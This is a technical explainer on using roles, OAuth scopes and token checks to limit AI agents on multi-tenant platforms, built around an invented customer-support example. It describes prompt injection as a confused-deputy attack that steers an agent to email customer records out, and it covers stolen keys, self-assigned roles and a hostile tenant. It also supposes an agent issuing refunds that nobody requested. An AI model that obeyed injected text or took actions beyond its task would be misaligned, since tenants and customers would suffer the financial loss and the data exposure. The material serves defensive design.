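# Roles and OAuth scopes as limits on AI agents in multi-tenant platforms

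## What an agent platform has to protect, and from whom

An AI agent is a program in which a language model selects the next action and ordinary software carries it out, for instance by looking up a customer or issuing a refund. An agent platform is a hosted service where organizations build and run such agents. A multi-tenant platform serves many organizations, called tenants, on shared servers and models, and must keep each tenant's data and agents separate from the others'.

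Roles and OAuth scopes decide much of what anyone may do on an agent platform. A role is a named bundle of permissions that an administrator assigns to a person, a program or an agent. OAuth is a widely used standard for issuing tokens, which work as digital passes, and a scope is a string in a token that names what its holder may do. Both mechanisms are older than language-model agents and suit programs whose developers fixed the behaviour in advance. It is much less clear how well they contain a program that picks its own actions.

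### A support platform with 50 tenants

In an invented example, a company hosts customer-support agents for 50 tenants, one agent per tenant. Each tenant has 10,000 customer records, so the platform stores 500,000 in all. Each agent can call four tools, which are functions outside the model: read_ticket fetches a customer's complaint, search_customer looks up records, issue_refund pays money back, and send_email sends a message.

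Suppose a staff member at one tenant asks the agent to sort out a ticket from a customer whom the shop charged twice. Her request starts a run, meaning one execution of the agent on a task, from the request to the final result. It goes roughly like this:

1. The platform checks who she is and whether she may start runs. It then passes her request to the model, together with the tenant's standing instructions and a description of each tool.
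2. The model produces a structured piece of text that amounts to "call read_ticket with this ticket number". Nothing has yet happened outside the model.
3. The runtime, which is the ordinary software around the model, picks up that text, decides whether to allow the call, attaches a credential and sends the call to the server that offers the tool.
4. The tool server checks the credential, fetches the ticket and returns its text.
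5. The runtime adds the ticket to the model's input. The model proposes another call, perhaps search_customer, then issue_refund, then send_email, until it produces a final answer.

The model's output turns into actions at step 3. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, bases its whole analysis on this step. It argues that a model's decision to call a tool is only a proposal, and that the system around the model still has to establish who is asking, decide whether to allow the call, enforce the decision and keep a record. The policy enforcement point, a component outside the model, allows or refuses each call.

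### Who acts, and who holds a credential

A principal is any person, program or agent whose permissions a system checks. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial whose vocabulary is still in use, Saltzer and Schroeder call the principal "the unit of accountability", meaning that when something goes wrong, the principal's name is the one in the log. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals of an agent system in five layers, which apply to the support platform as follows.

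| Principal | In the support example | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| User | The staff member who makes the request | Her own login or token |
| Operator | The platform company and the tenant's administrators | Administrative credentials; the operator also supplies the agent's |
| Agent | The model and its runtime | The runtime holds the credential for the tools; the model needs none |
| Sub-agent | A helper that the agent starts, say to summarize a long ticket | One of its own, or a share in the agent's |
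| Tool server | The service behind issue_refund | Its own key to the payment provider |

On a single company's system, the operator is one organization. On a multi-tenant platform, the platform company runs the infrastructure and each tenant configures its own agent, so two organizations share the operator's job. This split causes a good deal of later trouble.

Keeping the credential in the runtime, out of the model's input, stops the model from repeating it in an answer but doesn't prevent misuse, because the runtime attaches the credential to any call it allows. The customer who wrote the ticket has no login or other credential, yet his words reach the model at step 5 through the same channel as the staff member's. Surapani and colleagues make the general point that each tool server is both something to protect and a source of unvetted text.

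### Identity, permission and the two planes

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that principal may do what it asks. On Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and running agents, a caller with a missing or expired token gets a 401 error, while a recognized caller without the right role gets a 403, according to Microsoft's documentation. Most of the hard questions about agents concern authorization, because proof that a call came from a given tenant's agent is very little evidence that anyone wanted the action it requests, such as a refund.

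A permission allows one kind of access, such as reading a record but not changing it. A role is a named set of permissions, and role-based access control (RBAC) grants access by assigning roles to principals. In Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?*, an assignment combines a principal, a role and the set of resources the role applies to.

OAuth lets an application obtain limited access to a resource, either on behalf of the resource's owner or on its own behalf (Hardt, 2024, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*). The application receives an access token, usually short-lived, and sends it with each request. The token's scopes define the limits on access. The scope parameter is a space-delimited list of case-sensitive strings, according to the corrected wording in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2021). The support agent's token might carry "tickets.read customers.read",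 and without a scope such as "refunds.create" it should not give access to the payment service.

Microsoft also uses "scope" in a different sense. In its *Understand scope for Azure RBAC*, scope means the set of resources that a role assignment covers, at one of four levels from a single resource up to a group of subscriptions. One troubleshooting table for Foundry uses both senses, where the fix for a 401 involves the token's scope and the fix for a 403 involves assigning a role at the right resource or project scope. "Assignment level" is a clearer name for Microsoft's sense and leaves "scope" for the OAuth string.

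Cloud platforms also divide operations into two planes. Control-plane operations configure the platform, for example by deploying a model or assigning a role. Data-plane operations use it, for example by starting a run or calling a model. A platform can grant access to each plane separately. For example, Microsoft Foundry has a role that allows its holder to create model deployments but not to create agents or interact with them. In Foundry, building an agent is a data-plane operation, so someone with no administrative rights may still be able to write the instructions that an agent follows.

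Protecting one plane does not protect the other. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* gives the example of a lock that prevents users from deleting a database but not from deleting the data inside it through queries. The support agent works almost entirely on the data plane, so a tenant that locks down only its administrative settings has not restricted the agent's refunds and emails.

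### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection. Least privilege, one of the two that matter most here, means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and when someone misuses a privilege, there are fewer programs to examine.

An agent's job, unlike a conventional program's, is not known until somebody types a request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The minimal policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, that policy no longer fits the task.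 The system can wipe the agent's memory and work out a new policy, which is secure but loses useful context. Or it can adjust the policy while text from strangers is already in the agent's input, which nobody yet knows how to do safely.

The support platform has a milder form of the same problem. To settle the double charge, the agent needs one ticket, one customer record, one refund and one email address. A role that grants all four tools gives it access to 10,000 records and lets it propose any refund. An attacker can exploit this excess authority, or the agent can misuse it by mistake.

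Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An access token stores such a result. If an administrator withdraws a permission while a token is still valid, a server that checks only the token will keep allowing the access.

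Agents raise two further problems for this principle. First, the check needs an interface where it is clear what the action does. A call to issue_refund with a customer and an amount is easy to judge, but a browser agent's mouse click at some point on a screen is not. Christodorescu and colleagues regard finding the right level as an open research problem. Second, the check has to be dependable, so it can't be left to the model. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a guard that correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time. That is poor protection against an attacker, who can keep looking for inputs in the other 1%.

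### The confused deputy

Checking every call is not enough if the caller has permission but is acting for the wrong person. Hardy named this failure in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, with an example from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users of its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so staff had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user learned the billing file's name and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

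Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in its own directory, but some users had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when written and became wrong when the compiler received the extra licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and no way to state which one it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorizes its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because he did not have one.

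The support agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it has the tenant's authority to issue refunds and takes in text from customers who have no such authority. Its position is worse, though, because a customer's ticket can influence whether the agent calls a tool, which tool it calls, and with what arguments, while Hardy's user could influence only a file name.

In a prompt injection attack, an agent reads data containing text that the model treats as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why developers cannot stop this the way they stop SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection completely because a database engine keeps commands and data apart. A language model has no such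 division and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fix the flaw completely. He recommends assuming that an attacker can reach any tool the model can reach, and limiting the tools with safeguards that do not depend on the model.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents need some of the instructions they find in data, so a model cannot ignore them all. An agent learns how to use a tool by reading the tool's description, and a customer who asks for the receipt at a new email address may be making an ordinary request. Useful instructions differ from attacks in their source and in how far they change the task, and current agents keep poor track of the source.

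David C also cites a rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would remove the support agent's access to issue_refund as soon as it read a customer's ticket. This would be safe, but it would end automatic refunds. The tenant would need a staff member, or a check that the ticket's author cannot influence, between reading the ticket and paying the refund.

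### Four threats

Surapani and colleagues list six threats, sorted mainly by what fails. Sorting threats by who causes the harm gives four kinds, which need different defences.

An attacker who steals a credential can use it without going through the agent. The IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use. Static API keys work the same way, and on Foundry a key gives full access to a resource without identifying the user. The attacker's calls look just like the runtime's. What the credential covers and how long it stays valid limit what the attacker can do, regardless of how well the model behaves.

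An attacker who injects an instruction can misuse an agent's credential without the credential ever leaving the runtime. The attacker may be a customer with no account on the platform, and the right agent makes the call with the right token. Each call can also look normal on its own. For example, an agent that uses search_customer and send_email every day can be made to look up customer records and email them to an outside address, unless something restricts the recipients.

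An agent can also exceed its task when nobody is attacking it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarizing one GitLab issue, notices that it depends on another and decides to summarize both, which they count as helpful. On the support platform, an agent taking the same initiative might start with one double charge, find dozens of similar ones and issue refunds that no one requested. Filters for malicious text don't help here because there is none. Surapani and colleagues assume that models are unreliable rather than malicious. That assumption seems right for this threat, and the limit has to hold whatever the agent's reason for making the call.

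A hostile tenant is a paying customer with a valid account. It writes its own agent's instructions, supplies its own tickets and can experiment for as long as it likes. It wants the 490,000 records that belong to the other 49 tenants. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, and that every mechanism users share is a possible path for information between them. On the support platform, such paths could include the database, the tool servers and any store of earlier conversations. Narrow roles inside the hostile tenant don't protect the other tenants, since its administrators can assign themselves every role the tenant has. That protection depends on whether each shared component checks, at every lookup, which tenant made the request.

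## Roles: who may start runs, change agents and manage models

A clerk on the support platform needs to start runs and read the results. She does not need to change the agent's instructions or replace its model. A run affects one ticket, whereas new instructions affect every later run, and a new model can change the behaviour of every agent that uses it. Platforms mostly use roles to separate these permissions.

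### Users, roles and sessions

Designers of multi-user systems have worked with roles since the 1970s, for a long time without agreeing on what the word meant. NIST's *RBAC Library*, a reading list from the US standards institute, credits Ferraiolo and Kuhn with the first formal model, in 1992. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, turned the idea into a family of models, from simple to elaborate. The simplest has these parts:

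- U, R, P and S are the sets of users, roles, permissions and sessions.
- UA ⊆ U × R records which users hold which roles.
- PA ⊆ P × R records which permissions belong to which roles.
- user(s) is the one user behind session s, and stays the same for as long as the session lasts.
- roles(s) is the set of roles active in session s. The user must hold all of them, but may leave other roles switched off.

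A session then has every permission that belongs to at least one of its active roles:

permissions(s) = { p ∈ P : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ roles(s) }

Suppose a tenant on the support platform defines four roles. A *clerk* may start runs and read their results, a *builder* may edit the agent's instructions and attach tools, a *model manager* may deploy and select models, and an *approver* may approve large refunds. Dana is both a clerk and a builder. If she opens a session with only the clerk role active, she can start a run but can't edit the instructions. If she makes a mistake or an attacker takes over that session, the harm is limited to what a clerk can do.

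Both relations are many-to-many, so one user can hold several roles and one permission can appear in several roles. When Dana changes jobs, an administrator edits her rows in UA and leaves PA unchanged. Permissions in this model only allow actions, so giving someone another role can never reduce that person's access. Sandhu and colleagues treat a denial as a separate constraint.

Sandhu and colleagues define a user as a human being, but remark that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". Formally, this only requires adding the agent to U, the set of users, and treating each run as a session. But their access-control model lets the user decide which roles to activate. If the language model's output determined the agent's roles, a prompt injection could determine them too. The runtime would therefore have to set the roles before the language model processes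 any ticket.

### Hierarchies and separation of duty

The richer models add two features. The first is a role hierarchy, a partial order on roles in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. If *support lead* sits above *clerk*, support leads can start runs because clerks can, and nobody has to list the clerk's permissions again. Inheritance is transitive, so a role above *support lead* also gets the clerk's permissions.

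Constraints are the other addition. The best known is separation of duty, which stops one person from holding enough authority to commit fraud alone. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines two versions, each consisting of a set of roles, rs, and a number n of at least 2.

- Under static separation, no user may hold n or more of the roles in rs.
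- Under dynamic separation, a user may hold them all, but no session may have n or more of them active.

With rs = {builder, approver} and n = 2, the static rule stops whoever writes the agent's refund instructions from also approving its large refunds. A larger n gives a looser rule. Ferraiolo and colleagues mention an organization that forbids anyone to hold three of its four purchasing roles. In their example of the dynamic rule, someone who is both a cashier and a cashier supervisor must close the cash drawer and drop the cashier role before taking up the supervisor role.

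Role hierarchies can undermine these rules. If the support lead role inherits from both *builder* and *approver*, anyone who holds it would combine the duties that the tenant wanted to separate, without holding either role directly. The proposed standard therefore counts inherited membership too, so under the static rule above nobody could be a support lead.

Sandhu and colleagues warn that separation of duties breaks down if one person has two user identifiers, and on an agent platform this is close to normal. If a tenant gives its agent the approver role and lets Dana, a builder, write the agent's instructions, UA shows two users with one role each, and the constraint holds. But Dana can write "approve every refund under 500 dollars" and the agent will probably do it. To be useful, the constraint would have to count the roles of every agent a person can reprogram as that person's own.

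Sandhu and colleagues also reserve administrative permissions, which change the system itself (for example, by adding a row to UA), for administrative roles. If nobody may hold both an administrative role and an ordinary one, administrators can manage access but cannot use it themselves. The cloud platforms below only partly follow this idea.

RBAC does not control the order of operations. A role can include issue_refund, but it cannot require that somebody read the ticket first. Sandhu and colleagues place such sequences outside the model and expect other controls, added on top of RBAC, to handle them.

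### OpenAI: the role and the key must both allow the call

Each customer of OpenAI's developer platform has an organization containing projects, each with its own keys, files and other resources. According to OpenAI, a role at the organization level applies in every project, while a project role applies only in that project. Administrators can use preset roles or create their own, and can assign them to individuals or groups. If the support company built its agents on this platform, it could create one project for each of its 50 tenants.

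The preset roles treat the main operations like this:

| Operation | Organization reader | Project member | Project viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send requests to models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Threads, messages and runs | Read, write | Read, write | Read |
| Responses API | Read, write | Read, write | None |
| Fine-tuning jobs | Read, write | Read, write | Read |
| Agents in Agent Builder | Read | Read, write | Read |
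| Roles | Read | Read, write | Read |

Despite the name, an organization reader can create threads, messages and runs, and can start a fine-tuning job, which trains a model further on the customer's own data. Threads belong to OpenAI's Assistants API, which OpenAI had planned to close in August 2026, so the permission to create them may matter less by now, but a reader can also create responses through the newer Responses API. To give someone view-only access, an administrator needs to assign the project viewer role.

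Project members can start runs, rebuild agents and fine-tune models. A company that wants clerks who can only start runs has to write a custom role. OpenAI's system allows this because model requests, fine-tuning and Agent Builder are separate permissions.

When someone holds several roles, OpenAI grants the union of their permissions. The guide has no equivalent of Dana's clerk-only session, so all her roles count all the time. A program's calls usually carry an API key, however, and the key can narrow things down. For a call with a key, OpenAI checks that the key has the required permission and that its owner has a project role with the same permission. In symbols, a call that needs permission p succeeds only if

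p ∈ K ∩ (P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ …)

where K is the set of permissions on the key, and P₁, P₂ and so on are the permissions of the owner's project roles.

Say an engineer at the support company is a member of tenant 7's project and creates a key that permits only model requests. Her program sends a chat request, and OpenAI answers because both the key and the member role allow it. If the program then tries to create a fine-tuning job with the same key, OpenAI refuses because the key doesn't allow it, even though her role does.

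Her roles also limit what she can do with a key that has full permissions. According to OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions*, full permissions are the default for keys that belong to a user. If a project owner demotes her to viewer, chat requests with such a key should fail, because none of her roles now allows them. The project owner therefore does not have to find every key she has made.

A demotion may not take effect immediately, though. OpenAI advises customers to allow up to 30 minutes for role changes to spread through its systems. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same problem in reusing the result of an earlier check. The delay hardly matters when a person changes departments, but an agent can complete many runs in half an hour, so a role change alone is a poor way to stop one in an emergency.

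The last row of the table is worth testing before anyone relies on these roles. OpenAI lists write access to roles among a project member's permissions, but lets only owners manage project users. OpenAI does not explain in its guide whether members could use that write access to gain more permissions. It advises checking permissions with a non-owner account, which seems particularly useful here.

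### Microsoft Foundry: four roles across two planes

Foundry also has two levels. A Foundry resource holds the network settings, security settings and deployed models, and the projects inside it are where teams build agents. An administrator can assign a role at either level. Microsoft offers four main roles, which until recently had names beginning with "Azure AI":

| Role | Build agents | Manage models | Publish agents | Assign roles |
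|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry User | Yes | No | No | No |
| Foundry Project Manager | Yes | No | Yes | Foundry User only |
| Foundry Account Owner | No | Yes | No | Foundry User, plus registry and monitoring roles |
| Foundry Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Foundry User, plus registry and monitoring roles |

Some of Microsoft's pages differ from this table. According to the permissions reference for hosted agents, the Foundry Owner cannot assign roles, and an Account Owner can create the "agent application" through which a team publishes an agent. Microsoft's guide to authentication, which still uses the old role names, says the Project Manager can deploy models. *What's new in Azure RBAC documentation* records an update to all four roles in May 2026, which may explain some of the differences. An administrator should check the role definition in Azure itself before relying on a "No" in the table.

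Microsoft describes Foundry User as the least privileged of these roles, but it allows people both to use agents and to change them. It includes the permission ending in "agents/write", which is required to create an agent, add a version and switch the agent's own endpoint to that version. It also includes "applications/invoke/action", which is required to call a published agent. A clerk with this role could therefore change an agent she only needs to use. A custom role with only "applications/invoke/action" should prevent this.

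The "Publish agents" column also covers less than its name suggests. A Foundry User cannot choose the live version of an agent behind an agent application, because that is a control-plane operation. But when callers reach the agent through its own endpoint, the version is a setting on the agent that a Foundry User can change. A tenant that wants someone to review each new version before customers use it should therefore use an agent application. If an agent runs the tenant's own code, developers also need a separate role to upload that code to the container registry.

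An agent usually needs no assigned role, because it has implicit permission to call models through its project and store its session data. Some advanced set-ups require an explicit role, but Microsoft notes that Foundry User would then give the agent more permissions than it needs. The extra permissions include "agents/write", which allows creating and changing agents. An agent that reads customers' tickets should not have this permission, because an attacker who controlled one run might be able to alter all later runs.

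Fine-tuning needs permissions on both the data plane and the control plane. If a tenant wants a model trained on its old tickets, a developer first starts a training job, a data-plane operation that a Foundry User can perform. Agents can't call the resulting model until someone deploys it, which is a control-plane operation that requires "deployments/write" on the Foundry resource. Of the four roles, only Foundry Owner covers both steps. Microsoft's alternative is to give one person both the Foundry User and Foundry Account Owner roles.

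Requiring different roles to train and deploy a model is useful, though Microsoft presents this as a matter of finding the right role. A model trained on bad or stolen data does no harm to customers until somebody deploys it. If a developer trains the model and an administrator deploys it, the administrator can first ask what went into it. Giving developers the Foundry Owner role for convenience removes this check, because they can then do both steps themselves.

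### Access to single models

Permission to call any model may still be too broad. Models differ in price, and one fine-tuned on a company's customer data may reveal some of that data to anyone who can query it.

Snowflake, a cloud data company, controls access model by model in Cortex, its AI service. Snowflake's *Role-Based Access Control for Cortex LLM Models* (2025) announced the feature's general availability in April 2025. Each model has its own application role. For example, an administrator who wants analysts to use the translation model grants "CORTEX-MODEL-ROLE-ARCTIC-TRANSLATE" to the analysts' role. According to Snowflake's *Privileges and model access for Cortex AI Functions*, users also need one of two database roles and a general privilege to use AI functions. Every user in the account has the general privilege unless an administrator withdraws it.

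Snowflake also used to offer a cruder control, a single list of permitted models for the whole account. Under the schedule in *CORTEX_MODELS_ALLOWLIST deprecation and embedding model RBAC enforcement (Pending)*, roles replace this list on September 8, 2026. Accounts whose list was set to "All", the default for new accounts, automatically receive a role that covers every model. According to Snowflake's *CORTEX_MODELS_ALLOWLIST no longer controls model access (Enabled by default)*, that role also covers models Snowflake has yet to release, whereas an account with specific roles must grant a new one for each new model. An account that nobody has configured therefore restricts models very little, even though roles allow fine-grained control. The automatic role saves work, but an agent may gain access to a model that nobody at the company has tried.

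OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform* describes a setting that lets an administrator choose which models each project can use. This might suit the support company better, because it could limit each tenant's project to the one or two models its agent needs, regardless of who holds a role there. Fine-tuned models in the organization's Default project are an exception to the usual boundary between projects. Other projects can access them, so a model trained on one tenant's tickets should not be kept there.

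### Keys and service accounts

Roles limit a caller only if the platform knows who is calling. When a caller presents a token from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, Foundry looks up the caller's roles. Foundry's API keys don't identify the caller, so requests made with them bypass roles. On OpenAI's platform, by contrast, a personal key can do no more than its owner's role allows.

A key may not give access to every feature. According to Microsoft's authentication guide, a key works for calling models and fine-tuning but not for building agents or running evaluations. However, Microsoft's reference for project-level calls suggests broader access, because it offers a key as an alternative to a token for managing a project's resources. Unless a test on the actual resource shows otherwise, it is safer to assume that a stolen key also gives access to the agents.

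Keys can also undo a carefully written role. Microsoft publishes a sample custom role for a company whose staff should "only" build agents. Its data-plane part allows operations on agents and nothing more. Its control-plane part, however, includes "listkeys", the permission to retrieve the resource's keys. Microsoft does not spell out the consequence, but it seems to follow directly. Someone with the sample role could:

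1. retrieve a key, as the role permits;
2. send a request to a model, or start a fine-tuning job, with the key in place of a token;
3. succeed, because Foundry does not check roles when the caller uses a key.

The log would not show who did it. A company that copies the sample should remove "listkeys" unless it has a reason to keep it.

An administrator can also turn keys off, either for one resource with a Microsoft setting named "disableLocalAuth" or across a group of services with a policy that enforces the setting. Once the change takes effect, a caller who retrieves a key can't use it. The gateway that checks credentials may accept old keys for a few minutes, and in some cases for several hours, so Microsoft advises customers to send a request with an old key and confirm that it fails. Microsoft also warns in its description of the policy that Azure OpenAI Studio, a tool for development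 and testing, stops working without keys.

Most agents need a credential that does not belong to an employee, so that they keep working when an employee leaves. OpenAI provides service accounts for this. Each service account belongs to one project, and creating it also creates a key that can read and write every API resource in that project by default. The dialog for creating the key has no permission settings, so an owner has to restrict the key's permissions afterwards on another page.

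The support agent's runtime only needs to send requests to a model. With the default key, it could also read the project's files and start fine-tuning jobs, and so could anyone who stole the key. OpenAI's double check helps little if the service account has the ordinary member role, because that role includes most of these permissions too. An owner can remove the unneeded permissions in about a minute by restricting the key to model requests, but only if they know about the second page.

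### Roles that lead to other roles

The table of Foundry roles lists "No" under "Build agents" for the Account Owner, but an Account Owner can get around this limit. According to Microsoft's guidance, managers with this role cannot build in projects but can assign the Foundry User role "to themselves and others to start building". Account Owners are restricted in which roles they may assign, but that restriction doesn't stop them from assigning those roles to themselves.

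An audit of any principal should therefore begin with the roles it holds, add every role it could assign to itself, and repeat this for the added roles until no new ones appear. The principal can obtain all the permissions in the resulting set without anyone's help. For a Foundry Account Owner, the set contains Account Owner and Foundry User, the two roles that Microsoft recommends combining for fine-tuning. After one assignment, an administrator who was supposed only to deploy models can also train them and rewrite the agents that use them. Azure's general Owner role can assign any role to anyone, so its set includes every role. Snowflake says that its account administrator role has complete access to all AI features from the start.

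Sandhu and colleagues' remedy was to make administrative and ordinary roles mutually exclusive. Microsoft's similar pattern for "full access isolation" gives administrators the Foundry Account Owner role, developers Foundry User and project managers Foundry Project Manager, with permissions that supposedly do not overlap. But administrators can assign themselves the developers' role, so the isolation holds only if they choose not to.

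When administrators assign themselves a role, it appears under their name in the resource's list of role assignments, and a reviewer who compares that list with the intended one will find it. Using a shared key leaves no such trace. An alert on new assignments would reveal the change sooner, provided that the alert goes to someone other than the person who made the assignment.

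## OAuth scopes on agents, runs and tools

Dana's roles are records in the platform's database, but the server that handles her request for a run usually receives only an access token and its scopes. OAuth specifies how she obtains the token, but the platform has to define what each scope means and which scopes her roles entitle her to.

### Four parties and two flows

OAuth involves four parties. The resource owner is the person who can grant access, here Dana, acting for her employer, tenant 7. The client is the application that requests access, here the web console where she handles tickets. The authorization server verifies her identity and issues tokens. The resource server protects what the client is trying to reach, here the agent API that starts runs and returns their results.

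If Dana is present, the console uses the authorization code flow, together with an addition called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange):

1. The console generates a long random string, the verifier, and computes a hash of it, the challenge.
2. It sends Dana's browser to the authorization server with the challenge and a list of the scopes it wants.
3. Dana signs in on the authorization server's own page and approves the request, unless her company has already approved it for everyone.
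4. The authorization server sends her browser back to the console with a code that works once and soon expires.
5. The console sends the code and the verifier directly to the authorization server.
6. The authorization server hashes the verifier, compares the result with the challenge from step 2 and, if they match, returns an access token.

The console never sees Dana's password. *Authentication & access control*, a guide from LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, describes a simpler arrangement in which the client application collects the password and passes it on. PKCE protects against theft of the code, which other software might pick up as it travels through the browser. A thief who has only the code cannot get a token, because the verifier never left the console and nobody can feasibly compute it from the hash.

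Hardt's OAuth 2.1 draft requires PKCE for nearly all clients, but products don't always turn it on. Solace Agent Mesh, a platform for connecting agents and tools, can generate tools from a web service's OpenAPI description. According to Solace's *Configuring Tools*, PKCE is off by default when users sign in to these tools.

An agent uses the client credentials flow when no user is present, such as when the support agent works through the night's tickets at 3 a.m. The agent's runtime sends its own ID and secret to the authorization server and receives a token in the agent's name, without a browser, an authorization code or anyone's approval.

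Many tools accept either a separate token for each user or one token shared by all of an agent's users, and the choice affects whether the tool server can identify the user behind a call. For an OpenAPI tool in Solace Agent Mesh, the authorization code flow provides per-user tokens, while the client credentials flow provides a shared one. With the shared token, a payment service can't distinguish Dana's refund request from a colleague's, because both calls use the agent's token. AWS offers client credentials or an API key for OpenAPI tools behind its agent gateway, so the same limit applies there unless something else in the call identifies the user.

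### Inside an access token

Many authorization servers issue tokens in a format called JSON Web Token (JWT), which has a header, a set of claims and a signature. The claims in Dana's token might look like this after decoding:

```json
{
  "iss": "support-login",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "agent-api",
  "scope": "agent:run run:read",
  "tenant": "tenant-07",
  "exp": 1791367200
}
```

- *iss* is the issuer, the authorization server that created the token. Real issuers usually appear as web addresses.
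- *sub* is the subject, the principal the token is about. In a token from the client credentials flow, this would be the agent.
- *aud* is the audience, the one service that should accept the token.
- *scope* lists what the console may do with the token, which is to start runs and read them.
- *tenant* is the organization Dana belongs to.
- *exp* is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:00 UTC on October 7, 2026.

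Anyone who gets hold of an ordinary JWT can read these claims, because the token is signed but not encrypted. Changing any of them invalidates the signature.

The platform adds the tenant claim itself. AWS describes a function that runs when a user signs in, reads an attribute such as the department from the user's record and writes it into the token. The support platform could do the same with the tenant. The value must come from the platform's records, because if the console could supply it, Dana could choose her tenant.

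The name of the token claim that holds scopes also varies. AgentOS, Agno's server for running agents, expects an array called "scopes" by default, according to *Security & Auth*, while some identity providers use "permissions". A server that looks for the wrong name finds no scopes and should then refuse everything, but this is not guaranteed. When Solace Agent Mesh runs without logins, one endpoint that reports a user's capabilities treats an empty set of scopes as permission for everything. Solace's *Enabling Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* therefore recommends testing with an actual request to an agent.

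### The check at the endpoint

The agent API should run these tests in order on each request and stop at the first failure. It normally returns a 401 error if one of the first four fails and a 403 if a later one fails.

| Step | Test | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signature | Does the signature match a key the server trusts? | Anyone can write a token with any user, tenant and scopes |
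| 2. Issuer | Does the key belong to the issuer in the token? | One trusted issuer can create tokens in another's name |
| 3. Audience | Is this API the token's audience? | A token for another service works here too |
| 4. Expiry | Is the expiry time still ahead? | A stolen token works indefinitely |
| 5. Scope | Does the token include the scope for this operation? | Any valid token permits every operation |
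| 6. Ownership | May this subject, from this tenant, touch this particular object? | Dana can read other people's runs by changing the ID in the request |

The issuer test is easy to forget on a platform with a single login service, but it is essential when tenants use their own. AgentOS accepts a list of keys and tries each until one verifies the token. If the support platform did this with one key per tenant and skipped the issuer test, the administrator of tenant 12's login service could create a valid token for "dana" at "tenant-07".

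AgentOS checks a token's audience only if a developer sets "verify_audience" to true. Suppose Dana also uses a shift-planning application that relies on the same login service, and its operator is dishonest. The operator could take the token she sends to the planner and try it on the agent API. The audience check would reject that token, but without the check, any damage would depend on the token's scopes. The check matters more when an agent calls many separate tool servers.

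The difference between the last two tests causes the most trouble. The scope test checks whether the token allows a type of operation, but not whether its user may access a particular object. Say Dana requests run 4812, which belongs to tenant 31. Her token is genuine, current and meant for this API, and it includes "run:read", so it passes the first five tests. Only the run's record shows that it belongs to another tenant.

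*RBAC & Scope System Design*, by the software company Ascending, describes two separate checks that a request must pass. One component checks whether the token's scopes allow access to the endpoint, then another checks whether the user may view, edit or delete the specific resource.

AgentOS makes the ownership test optional for users with JWTs. Agno's *Per-User Data Isolation* describes the setting, which is off by default. While it is off, a caller with the right read scopes can query data across users. When a developer turns it on, AgentOS takes the user's identity from the verified *sub* claim, leaves other users' rows out of the results and rejects new rows attributed to another user. Developers have to apply this filter explicitly in any routes they add themselves.

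Administrators are an exception, although Agno's documentation is not entirely clear about which ones. A caller with the scope "agent_os:admin" bypasses isolation and sees everyone's data. However, according to Agno's scope reference, a managed role (one that AgentOS looks up for each caller) does not automatically bypass isolation, even if it contains this scope. Anyone who relies on isolation should test this by signing in as each type of administrator and trying to read another user's session.

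### Who may create, read and cancel a run

Each platform defines its own scope format. In Solace Agent Mesh, a scope has the form category:resource:verb. The scope "agent:hr-bot:invoke" allows a user to run one agent, and "agent:\*:invoke" allows a user to run any agent. According to Solace's *RBAC Reference*, access is by allowlist only, so the platform refuses a request unless the user's roles include the required scope.

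AgentOS writes scopes as resource:action, as in "agents:run". For agents, teams and workflows (fixed sequences of steps), it also accepts a longer form such as "agents:web-agent:run", which covers only the agent named "web-agent". It does not support the longer form for other resources, such as sessions and memories, so a scope that lets someone read sessions can't be limited to one session.

LangGraph developers write handlers instead of using a scope grammar. The server calls these functions for a given resource and action. A handler can refuse the request, allow it, or return a filter such as "owner is this user", so one function can check both scope and ownership. Runs belong to threads, which hold conversations.

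| | Create a run | Read a run | Cancel a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solace Agent Mesh | Needs "agent:\<id\>:invoke" | Own runs without a scope; others' with "activity:\*:read" or trace scopes | No such verb in the standard set; ownership governs a user's own tasks |
| AgentOS | Needs "agents:run" | Needs "agents:read" and "agents:run" | Needs "agents:run", plus ownership if isolation is on |
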